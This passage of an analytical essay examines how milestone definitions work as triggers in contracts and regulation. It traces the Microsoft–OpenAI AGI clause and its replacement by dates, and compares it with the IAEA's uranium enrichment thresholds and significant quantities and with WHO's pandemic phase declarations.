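| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and treats the Competent level as the closest to what many people had meant by AGI. A general system reaches that level if it performs well enough on most cognitive tasks, so people still have to decide what counts as "most".

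OpenAI drew up a different five-level scale, which included AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on it, and noted that researchers had no well-accepted definition of intelligence. Such a scale is useful for describing progress, but a contract would still have to specify which level counts as artificial general intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, with each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

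The ten separate scores are more informative than the total, because a model could reach 90% without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be seriously impaired. Weighting the ten scores equally is also a choice, and an employer might care far more about memory than about mental speed.

Still, a score could make a contract more workable if the consequences were gradual too. Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft 20% of it until AGI. With a single threshold, a dispute about whether a model has crossed it is worth $10 billion a year. If the share instead fell steadily from 20% at a score of 50 to zero at 100, each point would be worth $200 million a year. The companies would still argue, and OpenAI would have a reason to train its models for the test, but much less money would depend on any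 one judgement.

### The $100 billion definition

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a financial condition to their definition of AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to The Information, as quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform people, and notes that OpenAI didn't then expect an annual profit until 2029.

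This profit-based definition is a poor measure of intelligence. A mediocre system might qualify if it had a monopoly, and competitors might keep a brilliant one from qualifying by driving its price down to cost. The definition makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology was valuable enough for OpenAI to pay what it owed its early investors.

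Applying the profit figure still required judgement. The condition refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have to forecast a system's earnings, which would depend on future prices, costs and competition. Waiting until OpenAI had earned the money would have been easier to check, but could have delayed the finding by years.

### Opposed interests and an expert panel

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's most valuable technology by announcing that the company had reached AGI. The technology writer M. G. Siegler called this "a huge conflict of interest". Microsoft had the opposite interest, since it gained from every year without such an announcement.

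OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed honestly. OpenAI could reasonably have counted only computer work, while Microsoft could reasonably have insisted on counting all work. Each would probably have been more convinced by the reading that suited it.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The deal also reduced how much Microsoft could lose. The table compares these terms with the earlier ones and with those that replaced them six months later.

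| | Original terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, then a panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive only until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Commercial terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |

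Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. So OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI, but Microsoft would keep access to the models.

The panel resulted from bargaining. According to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and could have lost up to $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year.

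A panel prevents the company that benefits from a declaration from making it alone. It also discourages a premature declaration, since a public rejection would be embarrassing. But as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out, the companies had not published a clear definition or list of criteria, or said who would serve. Independent experts disagree about AGI too. A panel that favoured Google DeepMind's Competent level might reach a different verdict from one that required a perfect score on Hendrycks's ten abilities, so the dispute over the definition could shift to the panel's membership.

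The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. This was sensible because the main worry was that OpenAI would do so too early. A developer applying a safety threshold usually has an incentive to delay declaring that it has been crossed, and a panel that had to wait for the declaration would have nothing to review. Outside reviewers of AI developers' findings therefore need to be able to raise the question of whether a threshold has been crossed themselves.

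### Dates instead of a milestone

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on Microsoft's website that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They dropped the arrangement two months later, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

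OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI milestone, which nobody could test, with dates and a cap on payments. This is clearly better for dividing revenue, because anyone can check a date such as 2030 and neither company can move it by redefining AGI. But the old clause had also kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, in line with OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit everyone. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, however capable the models become.

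AGI may still feature in OpenAI's contracts. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* relays a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether the company goes public or achieves AGI. A stock market listing is easy to verify, so the condition could be met without a dispute over whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The same article contrasts these definitions of AGI with the benchmark favoured by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which is 10% growth in the world economy. Such growth would be hard to fake, but it would come long after the technology that caused it.

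### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Less than five months after the clause ended, OpenAI released Astra, a model it had just rated Critical in cybersecurity. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

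Brockman was also vague about when AGI had been reached. In an interview recorded before the release and reported by Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he said that either the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. That is a fair description of gradual progress, but an accountant could not have used it to determine when the payments stopped.

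When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman could say OpenAI had reached AGI without Microsoft losing anything, so nobody had to decide whether the claim was true.

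People who followed the launch disagreed about whether OpenAI had declared AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replied that OpenAI had made no official declaration, and called Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show that it was better than people at most economically valuable work. Under the October 2025 terms, this confusion could have started a legal dispute before any expert had looked at the model.

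Others looked for an outside judgment. In *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*, Ganglani (2026) reported that ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, would not call Astra AGI. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) noted that the American review Brockman had cited was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

OpenAI's charter still contains another promise that depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A forecast is a more practical trigger than AGI's arrival because no one has to identify the moment AGI is reached. But OpenAI makes the forecast and also decides whether its rival is safety-conscious, and here a positive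 finding would require it to stop competing independently. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published principles in April that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter does.

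## Enriched uranium and pandemic declarations

Microsoft and OpenAI had no instrument that could detect AGI. Uranium enrichment is just as gradual, but laboratories can measure it precisely, and international inspectors have done so for decades. Pandemics also develop gradually, and in 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared one on the advice of a committee. In both fields, officials set thresholds that trigger duties, and critics have argued that the thresholds are in the wrong place.

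### The enrichment scale and the line at 20%

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in centrifuges. Most reactor fuel is below 5%, and people usually call uranium "weapons-grade" at about 90%.

The critical mass of uranium, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, falls steadily as enrichment rises. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts it at about 400 kg for 20% uranium and 28 kg for 90% uranium under the same conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, nevertheless draws a line at 20%. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA classes uranium at or above that level as "direct use material", meaning that someone could make a nuclear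 explosive from it without enriching it further.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and produces P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work required is:

P × V(x of product) + W × V(x of waste) − F × V(x of feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), leaves waste at 0.3%, and makes 125 kg of 20% uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. This takes 5,991 kg of feed and leaves 5,866 kg of waste. V is 0.832 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the total is about 4,790 units. The table repeats the calculation for other enrichment levels, with 25 kg of uranium-235 in the product each time.

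| Enrichment | Weight of product | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Separative work | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 kg | 19 | 3,600 | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4 | 4,790 | 89% |
| 60% | 41.7 kg | 0.7 | 5,220 | 97% |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 0.1 | 5,360 | 100% |

The third column shows why the early steps take most of the work. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. By 20% enrichment, the plant has removed about 136 of those 140. To reach 90%, it has to remove nearly all of the remaining four.

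A country with plenty of reactor fuel can finish even faster by extracting less of the uranium-235 from each batch. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that starting from lightly enriched fuel leaves about one-fifth of the total effort. The formula gives 22% for a plant that starts with uranium enriched to 5% and leaves waste with the same share of uranium-235 as natural uranium.

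The 20% line therefore marks where uranium becomes usable in a weapon, at least in principle, but it is a poor indicator of how soon a country could have weapons-grade material. A line meant to leave time to respond has to be much lower. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set its limit at 3.67%.

### How much material counts as a bomb's worth

The IAEA also defines how much missing material should worry it. This "significant quantity" is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is a rule-out standard, like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, but it is numerical. The table combines the quantities with the detection goals from the earlier, 2001 edition of the glossary. The goals apply to countries where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

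| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused high-enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
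| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA assumes that a country diverting nuclear material has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. On that assumption, a monthly inspection could come too late, because a country that diverted plutonium metal the day after one inspection could finish the plutonium components before the next.

These duties change sharply at 20% enrichment. At 19.9%, a significant quantity is 377 kg of uranium and the goal is to detect its loss within a year. At 20%, it is 125 kg and the goal is one month, although the two materials are almost identical. For other purposes, such as deciding which sites count as nuclear facilities, the IAEA uses a smoother measure called the effective kilogram, which multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment.

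The agency also decides in advance how much error to accept. When planning its sampling, it aims for a 90% or 20% chance of detecting a given loss, depending on the level of assurance it wants, and usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't specify comparable error rates.

### Are the significant quantities too high?

The IAEA accepted its figures for significant quantities as provisional guidelines in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The IAEA has never changed them, and they were still in its 2022 glossary. By contrast, officials had to raise the export limits on supercomputers repeatedly.

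In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the IAEA's figures "technically indefensible". They argued that American designers had known since the early 1950s how to make bombs with much less material, and that enough of this knowledge had become public for other countries to do the same. They wanted the IAEA to lower the figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

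In their example, 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in a fuel plant's equipment each year, and the operators can measure the build-up to within 10%. After five years, 75 kg has accumulated and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, just under the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down for cleaning.

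In a 1994 letter that Cochran and Paine reprint, the IAEA replied that it had repeatedly reviewed the figures, considering the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had found too little reason to change them. It added that its assurance was "a continuum", because inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that the IAEA had known for some time that the figures were too high, but said that its member states set them. Lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year that inspections then cost.

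Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought a lower standard would be a mistake, because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build bombs with so little material. But the IAEA's safeguards are meant to stop governments, which have far more expertise.

The argument has changed little since. In 2021, the IAEA told Al Jazeera (*Iran nuclear deal*) that its methods could detect diversions smaller than a significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that adopting this figure would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to carry out about twice as many inspections.

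The critics have the better case on the physics, since an IAEA spokesman conceded the point. But the agency has a good reply about inspections, because if it lowered the figure without adding inspectors, it would mostly miss its targets. The harm comes from using one number both to estimate how much material a bomb requires and to set a target that inspectors have the resources to meet. The IAEA could publish the two figures separately, which would show governments how much risk they were accepting to save money.

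### Iran's uranium at 60%

Iran built up a large stock of uranium enriched to a level between the two best-known ones. Gulf News reported that in September 2022 it had 55.6 kg enriched to 60%, more than the 41.7 kg in a significant quantity at that level. Fortune (2025) reported that the stock had reached 408.6 kg by May 2025, up 133.8 kg, or more than three significant quantities, since the IAEA's previous report in February.

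Going from 59% to 60% enrichment, or from one significant quantity to nine, triggered no new category of inspection for Iran's uranium. The strictest detection goal already applied because the material was far above 20%. It was still below 90%, the level that most news reports treated as the important one, but Iran had already done about 97% of the enrichment work needed to reach that level.

Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, argues that weapons do not require 90% enrichment. He estimates that a stock of 408 kg could make six or seven simple weapons without further enrichment, compared with nine or ten after it. Measuring the stock in effective kilograms gives a similar result, since it equals 147 effective kilograms, about six and a half times the 22.5 in a significant quantity at 90%.

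In 2022, a diplomat estimated that Iran would need three to four weeks to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and that the IAEA would notice within two to three days. That left governments more than two weeks to respond, but only while inspectors had access.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, or about 98%. The IAEA now has no information about the stock's size, composition or location. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors have been unable to follow the material for so long that they have lost track of it.

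The IAEA should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss new inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks, and that it worried others would misuse confidential information about its sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors have never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing, and don't know exactly where it is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

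### What outside inspection can settle

When it has access, the IAEA is good at determining whether a country has crossed a threshold. Its inspectors don't work for the plants they inspect, have a legal right to enter declared sites, and take their own measurements. They don't decide what happens next, but report to a board of member states, which found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. This separation matters because an inspector who also had to choose the punishment would be under pressure to adjust the measurements.

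Inspection also puts the burden of proof on the inspected country. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. But the agency can't force a country to admit inspectors, and withholding its assurance has little effect on a government that has already accepted sanctions and war. Inspection also depends on some trust in how others will use the results, as Iran's fears about attacks and leaks show. METR's reviewers faced a milder form of this problem when Anthropic redacted evidence that might have helped its competitors.

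### Six phases for pandemic influenza

In April 2009, as a new H1N1 influenza virus was spreading from North America, WHO was using a newly revised scale of six pandemic phases, which were not based on a physical quantity. The table draws on Medical Xpress' *How WHO measures a pandemic* (2009) for the lower phases and on the WHO guidance as reproduced by FluTrackers and in Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals' *WHO Pandemic Phases* for the upper ones.

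| Phase | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people |
| 3 | The virus has caused occasional cases or small clusters, but doesn't spread easily |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It spreads between people in at least two countries in one WHO region |
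| 6 | It also causes community-level outbreaks in at least one country in another region |

The upper phases depend on where a virus has spread, not on how severe it is. A virus that causes only mild colds could reach phase 6 by spreading on two continents, while one that kills half the people it infects would stay below phase 6 if it were confined to a single region. WHO used this criterion because it can observe spread early, whereas severity takes longer to establish and varies from place to place.

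On 11 June 2009, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, raised the pandemic alert level to phase 6. By the previous day, 74 countries had reported more than 27,000 cases and 141 deaths, according to WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009). After consulting an emergency committee, which had 15 members according to Fox News, Chan concluded in her statement that "the scientific criteria for an influenza pandemic have been met" (WHO, 2009).

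The criteria left some room for judgement. Thirty of the 53 countries in WHO's European region had already reported cases, but cases among returning travellers don't amount to a community-level outbreak. In May, Britain, Japan and other governments had urged WHO to consider severity before declaring phase 6, although the definition didn't mention severity.

WHO's European office said in *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009) that the pandemic declaration was "not a statement about the severity of the virus". WHO's *What is phase 6?* (2009) called the pandemic moderate, because most people recovered without medical care and severe illness was about as common as in an ordinary influenza season. But CIDRAP's *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* reported that most severe and fatal cases were in people aged 30 to 50, a third to a half of whom had been healthy. Researchers led by the US Centers for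 Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65.

### What the declaration set off

In its guidance for phases 5 and 6, WHO planned to recommend a vaccine and to recommend that manufacturers switch to producing it if they hadn't already. Several European governments, including Britain's, had signed contracts in advance to buy vaccines once WHO declared phase 6. A declaration about geographic spread therefore committed them to spending money, however severe the disease was. France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them the following January, when it was clear that far fewer people wanted the vaccine.

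Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the names of most of the emergency committee's members secret until the pandemic was over, and by removing in May 2009 a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page about pandemics.

In 2011, an independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It faulted WHO for the secrecy, for a needlessly complex set of pandemic phases, and for failing to develop a consistent way of measuring severity.

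The unused doses are weaker evidence against acting early than they seem. A new influenza vaccine takes about six months to produce, so governments that waited for good data on severity before ordering would have received their doses after the autumn wave. Insuring against a severe pandemic meant accepting some waste. A better contract could still have reduced that waste, for example by committing a government to a small order at phase 6 and a larger one if hospital admissions rose above an agreed rate.

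### Four phases, then a "pandemic emergency"

ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)* recounts that WHO replaced the six phases in new interim guidance in 2013. The four phases are now interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* explains that these phases "are not linked to actions to be taken at the national or subnational level". Each country assesses its own risk and adjusts its response to the actual severity.

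This fixed the problem of 2009 by removing the trigger, so a mild pandemic no longer has to set off an expensive response. But a severe pandemic doesn't have to set one off either, and a government that wants to delay can always judge its own risk assessment inconclusive.

WHO had another formal alert, the "public health emergency of international concern", which also covers other diseases. It declared such an emergency for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO's director-general began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that by then had no legal effect under WHO's rules.

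In June 2024, WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty behind these alarms, to add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them. An international emergency reaches the new level if it involves a communicable disease and meets all four of these conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
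- It has exceeded those countries' capacity to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The director-general still decides, after hearing from an emergency committee. In May 2025, countries separately agreed in principle that participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, so the declaration is again meant to affect vaccine supply.

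The new definition is much closer to the harm than phase 6 was, because an outbreak that hospitals can easily handle shouldn't qualify. The words "high risk" also let WHO act before the damage is done. But WHO narrowed the proxy gap by accepting vaguer terms, since "widely", "substantial" and "high risk" are all less precise than a count of countries and regions.

### Inspectors and committees

The proxy gap was the main problem in 2009. By June, few people disputed that H1N1 was spreading on several continents. The argument was about whether spread alone should trigger an expensive response, and better surveillance would not have settled it. The unclear definition of a community-level outbreak changed the date of the declaration by a few weeks at most.

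Vagueness has hardly mattered for uranium, because nobody argues about what 20% means. The long dispute over significant quantities is about the proxy gap between a weight of material and a working bomb. Since June 2025, the main problem in Iran has been a complete lack of measurements, which better definitions would not fix.

A committee can weigh evidence that no instrument measures, such as how close hospitals are to being overwhelmed, and can act on a forecast. But outsiders can't repeat its judgement the way a second laboratory can repeat a measurement of enrichment, so they need to know who its members are and their reasons for the decision. An inspector's finding is easier to trust, but it shows only whether enrichment has passed the threshold. Outside testers could determine whether an AI model had crossed a threshold only if the developer had first specified which measurement would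 count.
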